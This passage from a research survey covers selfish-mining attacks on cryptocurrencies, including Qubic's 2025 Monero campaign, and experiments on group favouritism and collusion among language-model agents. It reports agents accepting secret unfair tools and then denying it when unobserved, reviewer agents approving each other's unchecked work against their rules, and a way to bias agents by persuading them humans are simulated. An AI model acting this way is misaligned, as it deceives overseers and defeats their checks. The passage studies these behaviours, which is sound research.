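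*The Miner's Dilemma* (Eyal, 2014) analyzes what happens when pools attack each other by withholding winning solutions. The attacking pool registers some of its own machines with a rival as if they belonged to ordinary miners. It loses the blocks those machines would have found but takes a share of the rival's income. The puzzle also becomes easier for everyone because fewer winning solutions reach the network.

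Suppose two pools each have a quarter of the computing power and the rest belongs to people who mine alone. If honest mining earns each member 100, Eyal's formulas give the following earnings per member, with pool 1 first:

| | Pool 2 doesn't attack | Pool 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pool 1 doesn't attack | 100, 100 | 90, 102 |
| Pool 1 attacks | 102, 90 | 92, 92 |

Two pools that can attack each other face a prisoner's dilemma. A pool earns 102 instead of 100 by attacking if the other does not, and 92 instead of 90 if the other does. When both attack, each sends about 15% of its machines into the other, and the network loses 7.5% of its useful computing power. Eyal found that a pool earns more when both attack than when neither does only if it controls a majority of all the power. With any number of pools, there is no Nash equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

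People who mine alone benefit when both pools attack. They earn 108, because the puzzle is easier and nobody can infiltrate them. Eyal thought the attacks might be good for Bitcoin, since they would drive miners out of large open pools and into small private ones whose members trust each other.

Eyal also noted that reports of such attacks were rare, which suggested that the pools had reached an understanding, perhaps an unspoken one. Pools face each other every day, so each can make its restraint depend on the others', as the battalions on the Western Front did. But a pool can't easily tell who is attacking it, whereas a battalion knew which enemy unit had fired. The pool can detect an attack because it receives too few winning solutions for the number of partial ones. However, the attacker can spread its machines over many small accounts, each of which would find a block only once a year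 on average, and replace the accounts every month. Eyal therefore considered the peace unstable.

*The Tight Bound for Pure Price of Anarchy* (2021) credits Luu and colleagues with showing that a single miner can also earn more by sabotaging their own pool than by mining honestly. Eyal, by contrast, treated a lone saboteur as losing money.

### Qubic's campaign on Monero

Researchers have rarely been able to study selfish mining on a live network. The best-documented case is on Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency designed to hide who pays whom. In 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its miners' computing power to outside tasks, used much of that power to mine Monero. It sold the Monero it earned to pay its miners bonuses and to buy and destroy its own QUBIC tokens, which supports their price. According to Cryptonewz's *Qubic Claims Majority Control of Monero Hashrate, Raising 51% Attack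 Fears* (2025), Qubic's share of Monero's computing power rose from under 2% in May to over 25% by late July. In August Qubic announced that it had passed 51%.

Rekt's *Hashrate Heist or Hype?* traces that figure to a run of 122 blocks, of which Qubic had mined 63. Monero produces a block about every two minutes, so the run lasted only about four hours. *The Qubic Minority Report* points out that counting blocks on the chain also exaggerates a selfish miner's computing power, because the strategy is meant to keep other miners' blocks off the chain. By Eyal and Sirer's formula, a selfish pool needs only 41% of the computing power to produce 51% of the blocks on the chain, even if other miners never build on its block in a tie.

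Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, independently measured Qubic's share of Monero's blocks. The blocks don't show who mined them, so Lee and Kim combined network records, the instructions Qubic sent its miners, and data collected by Monero users. They checked the results against keys that Qubic published at the end of each week. From August to mid-October, Qubic mined an average of 23.4% of all blocks, orphans included. Its share passed 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week. According to Bitcoinist's *Qubic Launches Dogecoin Mining Phase 3*, Qubic later claimed a peak of 45% in one week, though it still spoke of a "51% takeover demonstration".

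Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic appeared to be withholding blocks. It held an average of 28.3% of the power in those periods. They estimated γ at close to zero, because Qubic's blocks tended to reach other miners late. With γ that low, a pool needs more than a third of the power to profit from selfish mining, so in theory Qubic should have lost money, and it did. Over those periods and the gaps between them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the 11,505 it could have expected from honest mining. Monero adjusts its difficulty continuously, so Qubic benefited sooner than it would have on Bitcoin. Without that benefit, the shortfall would have been about twice as large.

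Totals for the whole campaign, worked out from their counts, show how far it was from the profitable case:

| | Found | On the main chain | Orphaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubic | 13,782 | 12,555 | 1,227 (8.9%) |
| Other miners | 45,162 | 43,382 | 1,780 (3.9%) |

Qubic lost a larger share of its own blocks than it destroyed of other miners' blocks. The true share for the other miners is probably somewhat higher, because the researchers likely missed some of those miners' orphaned blocks.

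Some of Qubic's losses came from poor coordination. At least eleven times, its miners produced two blocks that competed with each other, which can't help a pool whatever its strategy. Qubic also changed its block release rules over time, and during its most active period it often published blocks early to avoid ties.

Eyal and Sirer's rule that miners choose randomly between tied branches protects a network against a pool whose blocks spread quickly, but it would have helped Qubic, whose γ was low. The rule would have raised γ to 1/2. At that value, their formula gives a pool with 28.3% of the mining power 30% of the rewards, so Qubic's selfish mining would have made a small profit.

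Eyal and Sirer considered whether honest miners could infiltrate a selfish pool and publish its secret blocks, but expected managers to find and expel anyone who leaked them. Volunteers defending Monero listened in on Qubic's internal network, reconstructed some of its hidden blocks and tried to release them early. Qubic encrypted its messages, and after the volunteers broke the first encryption scheme, it changed its methods several times. It then left the transactions out of the data it sent its miners, so that nobody outside could rebuild a block in time. Lee and Kim couldn't establish whether the leaks reduced Qubic's earnings, but they found that its network became more centralised.

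The campaign lost money but did disrupt Monero. ForkLog reported that on 14 September 2025 a hidden chain, which it attributed to Qubic, replaced 18 blocks of the public chain and cancelled 117 transactions. Oramas (2025) noted in *Monero Jumps 7% Despite 18-Block Reorg and Security Concerns* that many users blamed Qubic but nobody had officially confirmed its role. A shop that handed over goods after waiting only a few blocks could have lost its payment.

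Other small networks have fared worse. Coin Metrics' *Monero’s Stress Test & The Risks to PoW Security* describes an attack on Ethereum Classic that replaced thousands of blocks, and notes that smaller networks often have far less computing power defending them than Bitcoin does.

### Whether pools hold back to protect their own wealth

A well-known objection to selfish mining is that a pool that attacks a currency damages its own property. As *Undetectable Selfish Mining* (2023) explains, the attack leaves an unusual pattern of orphans, so people would know that somebody was doing it even if they couldn't tell who. If the coin's price then fell, the pool could make less money despite earning more coins. In the example with 40% of the power, the pool earns 21% more coins, so a price drop of more than about 17% would wipe out the gain. The drop would also reduce the value of any coins the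 pool had saved and of machines useful only for mining that currency.

Bitcoin's history gives this objection some support. Eyal and Sirer wrote in 2013 that some pools already had more than a quarter of the mining power, and at times more than a third, yet they knew of none that had broken the rules. In June 2014 the pool GHash.IO produced over half of Bitcoin's blocks for one day. Eyal reports that it had done nothing wrong, but after an outcry it reduced its share and promised to stay below 50%. These pools may have been protecting the value of their coins, but the weeks of losses at the start of an attack would also have deterred them.

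The objection depends on people noticing the selfish mining. *Undetectable Selfish Mining* presents a version of the strategy whose orphaned blocks look statistically like those caused by ordinary network delays. A pool using it could take more than its share of the rewards without alarming investors.

It also assumes that the price will fall when people do notice. Qubic announced its campaign publicly, but Monero's price on 17 October was only 1% below its price on 1 August, according to Lee and Kim. Oramas reports that the price stayed flat after the 18-block reversal in September and then rose 7.4%. One failed takeover can't show how a market would react to a successful one, and prices change for many other reasons. Still, a pool that expected a similarly mild reaction would have little reason to fear discovery.

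The argument is weakest when attackers don't depend on the currency. Lee and Kim raise the possibility of a Goldfinger attack, Kroll and colleagues' term for an attack whose benefit comes from damaging a currency rather than mining it. Someone who had bet on the price falling could profit this way, as could a rival.

Qubic had at least a promotional motive. In a press release carried by the National Law Review, *Qubic Overtakes Monero’s Hash Rate in Live “51% Takeover Demo”*, it boasted that a project worth $300 million had beaten one worth $6 billion. If publicity was the aim, the 460 missing blocks were a modest advertising cost, though QUBIC's price fell 43% over the same two and a half months.

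Qubic sold the Monero it mined, so a fall in Monero's price would have hurt it less than a pool that kept its coins. Its miners' equipment could also be used for other work. Bitcoinist reports that when Qubic stopped mining Monero in April 2026, it used its ordinary processors and graphics cards only to train its own AI system and began mining Dogecoin with specialised machines.

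## Group favouritism among language-model agents

Miners join a pool because it pays them, but AI agents are not paid, so a subgroup of them would need another reason to act together against a larger system, possibly loyalty. Researchers have looked for such loyalty in language-model agents (language models that take actions over many steps), mostly by adapting Tajfel's experiments with people in arbitrary groups. His method, called the minimal-group design, removes most reasons for favouring one's own group except its label.

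### Early reports of bias

Some of the first evidence came from the text models wrote rather than the decisions they made. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) had 77 models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". The models favoured "us" and disparaged "them" much as people do. An earlier version of the paper (2023) found that models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders but no less partial to insiders. A model trained on human text might well complete such sentences as people do without showing the same bias in its decisions.

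Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, had agents from six model families interact for 500 turns. When agents could see group labels, they came to trust their own group more. Other researchers gave models a single decision with no history and reported strong bias from the label alone.

### Labels when giving has a cost

Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, argues that the single-decision experiments are all flawed because the agent gives away points it could never have kept. Chen ran about 4,400 simulated societies on fifteen OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models.

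A typical society has eight agents in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divides ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and builds up a log of what it gave and received. It then makes a series of separate decisions with no memory of the earlier ones. Because Chen could show or withhold both the log and the labels, the experiment separates two effects:

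- The label effect is the extra favouritism that appears when an agent with no log sees the labels.
- The history effect is the further favouritism that appears when it sees the log as well.

The agent must divide all ten points between an insider and an outsider in the costless task, but may keep some in the costly task. Favouritism is the insider's points minus the outsider's, so a split of 8 and 2 scores 6.

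| Model | Label effect, costless | Label effect, costly | History effect, costless | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

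On gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the label effect fell from 6.23 to 1.84 once giving had a cost. It fell on all twelve OpenAI models where it had been large, from a median of about 6 to about 2. History then became the main source of favouritism. Its effect was positive on 13 of the 15 OpenAI models, generally grew with the number of rounds, and extended to newcomers who carried a group label but had never interacted with anyone. History had seemed unimportant in the costless task because agents already gave insiders most of the points based on the label alone, which left little room for history to increase their share.

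Part of the fall in the label effect occurred because agents gave away fewer points. In one set of runs, agents that could keep points kept about four, which left six to give and made 6 the highest possible score. As a share of the points given, gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism fell by about half, from about 62% to about 31%, while its raw score fell by 70%.

The history effect has the opposite problem, because agents that had seen a history kept fewer points and so had more to share unequally. This can't explain the whole effect, though. With a history, gpt-4.1-mini had a favouritism score of about 5.6 and kept at most 2.8 points, so its favouritism was still at least 56% of what it gave.

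### Copying what the group does

An agent that favours its group after ten rounds together might have become attached to it, or might just be doing what it saw the others do. To find out which, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones and hid the labels at the moment of decision. These are the favouritism scores in the costly task:

| Model | Each group favoured itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Groups favoured themselves, but this insider was stingy and this outsider generous |
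|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

All eighteen models gave more to the outsider after seeing their own group favour the other side, a reversal that a fixed attachment to the group would not produce. Chen concludes that the agents conform to the behaviour they have observed. Montrey and Shultz's simulated individuals likewise came to favour their group without liking it.

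A person's own record could matter more than the group's. In the last column, the eleven stronger OpenAI models sided with the generous outsider, while the four smallest sided with the stingy insider.

Chen also reinterprets Lee's finding that some favouritism survives when the labels are hidden. Chen attributes it to agents recognising individuals they remember, rather than to a lasting group bias. When Chen gave the two candidates new names as well, the favouritism dropped to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

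In live societies, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies. But it favoured insiders by 5.61 points after reading a log in which each group favoured itself. This favouritism was 4.96 points when the log contained only other agents' choices, and 0.23 when it contained only Astra's own past choices. Astra's societies apparently stayed fair because every agent started with an even split and then saw only even splits.

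Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much the same way. Claude Opus 5.5, however, copied generosity towards outsiders but hardly copied favouritism towards insiders.

If this is right, testing a model among copies of itself can give false reassurance. Agents that share evenly with one another might start favouring their own group after joining a team whose members already do. This prediction comes from scripted logs and needs to be tested with different models actually working together.

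### Loyalty under pressure

A subgroup that defects needs members who stay and don't expose one another. Chen tested something close to both. After the ten rounds, agents in societies with a rich, a middling and a poor group were offered a chance to switch groups for free. No agent accepted on eight of the fifteen OpenAI models, and at most 10% did on six more. Agents on some weaker models were much more likely to switch when the richer group invited them, and every gpt-4o-mini agent did.

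The agents' attachment to their group depended on good treatment. When two members of an agent's own group targeted it and the rest went along, between 92 and 100% of agents on 14 models gave up three of their ten points to leave. Agents also did not punish deserters. Human conspirators often rely on the fear of such punishment, so a subgroup of these agents would lack one of the usual ways to keep its members together.

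When a group member was caught cheating, nearly all agents on 14 models gave up a point to disavow it publicly. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share of agents that disavowed it fell to 44% on gpt-4.1, 42% on gpt-4o and 8% on o3. An agent that would otherwise condemn misconduct may therefore keep quiet when its group condones it.

When an agent moves a point from an outsider to an insider, B = 1 and E = −1, so the total stays the same. None of these point-sharing decisions is therefore subgroup defection in the strict sense. To show that agents will harm the whole to benefit their group, researchers would need a game in which favouritism lowers the total.

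### Humans as the outgroup

In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) divided 64 agents, all running on gpt-4o-mini, into two equal groups to play a game. Each agent chose one of thirteen columns, which set the payoffs of two other participants. Column 7 gave both the same payoff, and lower columns favoured the participant from the agent's own group.

The researchers varied how much the outsider lost for each point the insider gained. In the harshest version, moving from column 7 to column 5 gave the insider 4 points and took 5 from the outsider. The agent making the choice lost no points, so B = 4, c = 0 and E = −5, which satisfies the test for subgroup defection (4 > 0 > −1).

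In another condition, all 64 agents formed one group and Wang and colleagues told them that the other consisted entirely of humans. The average columns chosen were:

| Outsider's loss compared with insider's gain | Other group: agents | Other group: "humans" | "Humans", after tampering with agents' beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About double | 4.67 | 6.73 | 6.02 |
| Equal | 4.17 | 6.72 | 2.88 |
| About half | 2.84 | 6.95 | 2.22 |

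When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose columns close to 7. They favoured insiders over other agents in all three versions, though less strongly in the one where doing so destroyed points. They did not favour insiders over humans.

The favouritism returned when the researchers undermined the agents' belief that the humans were real. They added a notice to each agent's profile saying that the study was a simulation, and inserted sentences into its memory doubting that any live person was present. The last column of the table shows the results with both changes.

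The agents were fair to participants they took for human and biased against those they believed to be simulated, which is nearly the opposite of the title's suggestion that agents regard people as the enemy. In this experiment, the belief that those participants were simulated was correct. An attacker could exploit the bias by persuading an agent that the real people it deals with are simulated. In a small test, a filter removed the bias by replacing unverified claims about identity with a note of uncertainty.

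Other features of the experiment may have inflated the effect. The allocation cost the agents nothing, and Chen found that adding a cost reduced the label effect on this same model from 2.72 to 1.53. The prompt cast each agent as a pupil at a boarding school, which could lead it to imitate a teenager's loyalty to a team. Each agent was also told that its own outcome depended on what others gave it. When Yamagishi removed that dependence from Tajfel's design, people stopped favouring their group.

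### Whose wrong answers agents accept

Favouritism can also affect what agents believe. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave twelve open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) questions with one correct answer. Each model first saw seven peers agree on the same wrong answer. The groups were colours, model families, or AI and humans. The table gives the share of cases in which the model abandoned its own judgement for the majority's, averaged over those three divisions:

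| Who gave the wrong answer | Answering at once | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Peers with no group labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Own group | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Other group | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| Own group, with one outsider giving the right answer | 21.4% | 8.0% |

When models answered immediately, they followed their own group's mistake more often if an outsider gave the correct answer than if nobody objected. In comparable experiments without group labels, people conformed far less when they had a single ally. When the models reasoned step by step, the average differences between the rows above were no longer statistically significant. A warning from outside a subgroup may therefore backfire on agents that answer without reasoning.

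The models did not significantly discount human majorities, which fits what Wang and colleagues found before they tampered with the agents' beliefs. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* tested eight models, both by asking whom they trusted and by showing them examples of each side's performance, and found that the biases were inconsistent. These results offer little support for the idea that AI systems generally prefer their own kind.

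In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found similar favouritism among agents that played fictional people. The agents accepted wrong answers more often from peers with similar personas, and removing the persona descriptions brought the difference close to zero.

### Model-family labels

Many systems now combine models from several companies, and each agent may see from names in message headers which models the other agents run on. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information affects groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five open-weight model families.

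In one game, the agents had to elect a leader with at least three quarters of the votes. In the other, they voted to remove one another until only a few remained. Each round, every agent cast a vote and sent it, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. All the agents had the same goal, and no agent gained if a member of its own family won or survived.

When agents could see family labels, they messaged and agreed with their own family enough to form factions. Factions formed in all 24 configurations with family labels and in none of the 12 without. Groups that saw the true families needed on average 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens (the units of text that models process) to reach a decision. Their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

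Del Giudice and colleagues then gave the agents false family names, and the factions mostly followed the false names. Colours had the same effect. The models were therefore responding to information about their peers in the prompt, not recognising relatives by writing style. In a third task, the agents elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question counted for the whole group, and visible labels made a correct answer about 10% less likely.

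The factions harmed the whole without helping their own members, so their behaviour was closer to a coordination failure and was not subgroup defection. The favouritism also needn't involve loyalty. An agent that has to pick two recipients from eight similar peers needs some rule for choosing, and it can use a shared label. Once votes start to follow the labels, the conformity that Chen describes could lead more agents to vote the same way. That would explain why labels mattered so much here and so little in Chen's task, where following the label meant giving up points.

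The simplest remedy is to hide the labels from the agents but keep them visible to the software that manages the agents. No one has tested whether larger proprietary models would form factions in the same games.

### How far the results depend on wording

Small changes to a prompt can create or remove much of this favouritism. In Chen's costless task, deleting the statement that the agent would receive nothing either way cut the share of 10–0 splits from more than half to a quarter, although the available choices were the same. Chen interprets this to mean that a free choice between two groups invites the model to act out its membership.

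The history effect can also depend on the prompt's wording. When Chen rewrote the prompt in plain prose, the effect on gpt-4.1-mini fell from 3.77 to −0.10. Only the nine stronger models kept an effect above 2 in all four wordings, so the claim that history drives favouritism is much better supported for them than for gpt-4.1-mini, the small model that gives the clearest example of it. For every model and wording, labels had little effect when giving left the giver with less.

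Models can also refuse to divide points between groups. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, refused in 10 to 24% of cases when it had no persona and in less than 5% when it had an agreeable or disagreeable one. A study that excludes refusals may overstate how readily a model favours one group.

A deeper problem with the costly task is that the cost exists only in the prompt. Halevy and colleagues' players took home the money they kept, but a language model can't spend its points. Chen has shown that models behave differently when a prompt describes a sacrifice. We can't tell from these games whether an agent at work would give up computing time, or fail its own task, to help another agent.

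A test that detects bias in a single agent couldn't predict how a population of agents will split. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 agents that exchange opinions, gain trust in those they agree with, and learn the opposite of what distrusted agents tell them. Some of the agents overestimate how much they agree with members of their own group. The population splits either along group lines or into two camps unrelated to group membership, depending on how many agents have this bias and how strong it is. Camps form even when no agents are biased.

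Conformity seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to agents at work, because they often share logs and messages that show what other agents have done. Caticha and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents adopted goals from one another when they broke into another company's systems during security tests in July 2026. A better experiment would give agents a real shared task, let some of them gain by damaging it, and vary only what the others had seen them do.

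## Collusion inside teams and markets of language-model agents

Most of the favouritism in these experiments moved points from one agent to another without lowering the total. To find out whether some agents will damage a common task for their own benefit, researchers need a task whose best possible result they know. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses three such tasks: assigning software jobs, scheduling hospital patients and arranging meetings. The agents discuss their plans and then choose what to do, and a formula scores the whole team on their choices.

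### Measuring the damage as regret

Nakamura and colleagues measure the harm by the team's regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best one possible. Suppose four agents each take one job, a job's value depends on who does it, and two agents can't usefully work on the same one. A and B secretly agree to take the jobs they like best and talk C and D into poor ones:

| Agent | Points in the team's best plan | Points earned | Most it could have earned, given the others' choices | Own regret |
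|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (colluder) | 8 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| B (colluder) | 8 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| C | 12 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 12 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Team | 40 | 32 | | |

The colluders together gain 6 points without giving up any, and the other two agents lose 14, so the team's regret is 8. This meets the test for subgroup defection because the subgroup gains while the team as a whole loses (6 > 0 > −8).

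A team of honest agents that plans badly also has regret, so identifying who benefited requires a second measure. An agent's individual regret is the most it could have earned, with the others' choices unchanged, minus what it earned. The coalition advantage is the outsiders' average individual regret minus the colluders' average, here 3 − 0 = 3.

This measure can miss part of the harm. C earned 7 points less than in the best plan, but only 3 of those points count as its regret, because a colluder had already taken the job worth 12. If colluders take the best jobs and the others choose the best of what remains, the coalition advantage may be zero.

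### Collusion on paper

The main experiment covered 19 models. Each team worked once with only a public channel and once with an extra private channel between two agents picked at random. Nobody told those two to collude. Another language model then rated the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

In February 2026 Nakamura and colleagues reported that most models tended to collude when given a secret channel. Their later analysis supports this only for what the agents wrote. With the secret channel, the collusion rating rose by 0.51 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. The coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on what the agents did. The advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, which is close to what chance would produce.

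Even the evidence from the messages is weak. In one sample message from a private channel, an agent says which job it wants, suggests another for its partner and proposes that they avoid duplicating work, all of which a good teammate might also write. One version of the rating scale gives 2 points for mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a rise of half a point needn't indicate collusion. The private channel also gave two agents more room to talk, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of that extra room from the effect of secrecy.

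GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In 50 pairs of runs, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. The researchers chose this model for more testing because it had already shown a large effect, so they treat the result as exploratory.

Nakamura and colleagues use the phrase "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude and then often choose ordinary actions. This doesn't always reflect reluctance. Agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight model, were told to maximize their coalition's reward and still gained little, even when they could choose their jobs first. They didn't take the better jobs available to them. Instructions that encouraged deception and manipulation produced a smaller advantage than a simple request to maximize the coalition's reward.

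When agents did have instructions to collude, their success depended heavily on their position in the team. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually achieved their aims, while coalitions of ordinary departments often failed. With the supply agent's help, coalitions told to harm the hospital even if it hurt them too raised the team's regret from less than 0.1 to between 0.16 and 0.3, on a scale where 1 is the worst result. Persuasion helped most consistently when colluders presented bad advice as helpful. Claiming authority sometimes more than doubled the colluders' own regret, because both went for the same job.

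The tasks were short, and in most experiments all the agents ran on the same model. The experiments don't show what colluders might learn to do over weeks of working together.

### Accepting an unfair advantage

The researchers behind *Colosseum* set up the private channel themselves. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested whether agents would accept one when they were free to refuse. They used two games with four players each:

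- In Liar's Bar, players lay cards face down and say what they are. The next player can challenge the claim, but whoever loses the challenge runs a growing risk of elimination.
- In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five turns.

One agent is offered a private channel or private hints about strategy. The standard offer describes the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. If the agent accepts, it picks a partner, and the tool works only if the partner accepts too. Neither agent faces a stated penalty for refusing.

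Ten of the twelve models in the main experiment accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, until Zeng and Rudzicz removed the references to unfairness and kept the tool the same. They found a similar pattern in four newer models:

| Model | Channel, described as unfair | Channel, neutral description | Hints, described as unfair | Hints, neutral description |
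|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Someone trying to recruit an agent into a conspiracy has no reason to call the plan unfair, so a model's refusal of the standard offer is not very reassuring. But accepting the neutral offer isn't clear evidence of bad intent, because many competitive games allow private alliances, and an agent that isn't told the plan is unfair may assume that this game does too.

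Under the same neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted harmless tools at most 37% of the time, so the models weren't just accepting whatever they were offered.

A colluder also needs a willing partner. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of hints but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a working alliance.

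Some of the newer models later denied accepting a tool. This happened in 72 of 456 tests, almost always when the model had been told that the observer couldn't check its record. Claude Sonnet 5 also denied accepting tools that were fair to everyone, so its denials don't necessarily show that it was trying to hide something it considered wrong.

### Whether colluders wanted others to lose

Zeng and Rudzicz studied actual play in only four models, all small and open-weight. In Liar's Bar, colluders with a private channel challenged 31% of the time, down from 98%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. They used most of their messages to share the contents of their hands, pick targets or promise not to challenge each other.

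In Cleanup, the players outside the alliance almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing others. Their scores levelled off while the colluders continued to earn points. Zeng and Rudzicz measured equality on a scale where 1 means all four players have the same score. Equality was 0.94 without a tool, 0.79 with the hints and 0.67 with the private channel. It would be 0.67 if, for example, each colluder earned about five times as much as each of the other two players.

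A player who cares only about its own score has a reason to freeze its rivals, because it can then collect more of the apples, so freezing them does not necessarily show hostility. Liar's Bar players received hints to spare their partner and challenge the others, so some of the colluders may simply have been following that advice.

The goal of winning seems to matter for some models. When Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximize survival and points, acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 24% for DeepSeek-R1. The eight open-weight models they ran didn't change their decisions. To separate ambition from hostility, an experiment would need two tools, one that only helps the colluders and one that also hurts everyone else, like the two pools in Halevy and colleagues' game.

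### Approving work without checking it

Agents that are supposed to check each other's work can collude without a secret channel by lowering their standards. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026), two agents worked together for ten rounds. In every round, each agent completed a task, such as testing a piece of code, and then approved or rejected the other's work.

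The reviewing agents had instructions to approve work only after reading the complete log of how the other agent had done it. But they could exchange only about 1,000 characters per round, and the average log had 5,289, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. They therefore had to reject the work to follow the rule.

The rewards encouraged agents to break the rule. Each verdict that matched the truth earned the pair 10 points, whether or not the agent had seen the log. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *PROVE* that approving work unseen earned 8.7 points on average and rejecting it earned 1.3, because agents in their runs solved about 87% of their tasks. An agent that obeyed the rule therefore learned after most rounds that its verdict had been wrong.

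Shi and his co-authors tested ten models. The two agents approved each other's unverified work in 66% of all rounds and at least once in 94% of runs. This became the norm in 79% of runs. Stronger models weren't reliably better. Luo and colleagues separately scored ten of the task sequences, and the rate was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 14% for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller model.

Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which the pairs got there:

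1. **Open agreement.** The agents discussed the problem and agreed to approve each other's work. Gemini 3.7 Flash did this in 90% of its runs.
2. **One agent following the other.** One agent approved without the log and earned the reward, and the other then lowered its own standards. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5%.
3. **Separate decisions.** Both agents concluded on their own that they could ignore the rule. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 68% of cases.

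Monitoring only the agents' messages would reveal an agreement in the first case but not in the third. The agents' private notes are more revealing. Luo and colleagues report that 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first approved work without the log.

When the researchers rewarded every approval, whether or not the work was correct, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of collusion fell from 72% to zero, so the agents weren't just trying to earn points. Rzeczpospolita takes the drop to mean that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it as serving the task's real purpose of judging the work correctly.

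Both agents on the team took part, so any loss fell on the principal, but it isn't clear that the principal lost anything. In Luo and colleagues' own runs of Qwen3.6-27B, 62 of every 100 verdicts approved good work unseen and 10.5 approved faulty work unseen. The rule required rejecting all of this work. The principal was therefore worse off only if approving a faulty piece of work does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is plausible for code that controls a medical device but less so for a first draft.

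### What ends the collusion

If the reward caused the agents to collude, removing it might be expected to stop them. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this with a shorter version of the same game. He saved the history of each pair after it had approved unverified work twice, then resumed the game from that point under different conditions. He did this with 45 histories from three models. The table gives the share of later rounds in which both agents approved unverified work:

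| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents know | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
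| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion, but it was not needed to keep it going. Telling the agents that the reward had stopped and the rule still applied made little difference for two of the three models.

Replacing one agent solved only part of the problem. Without a reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but its partner kept approving unverified work in 56 to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. On the Western Front, the truce survived after outgoing battalions explained it to their replacements, but the newcomer here didn't adopt its partner's habits just by talking to it. This is consistent with Chen's finding that agents copy their group, because Chen's agents had read a record of the group's behaviour and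 had no rule against copying it.

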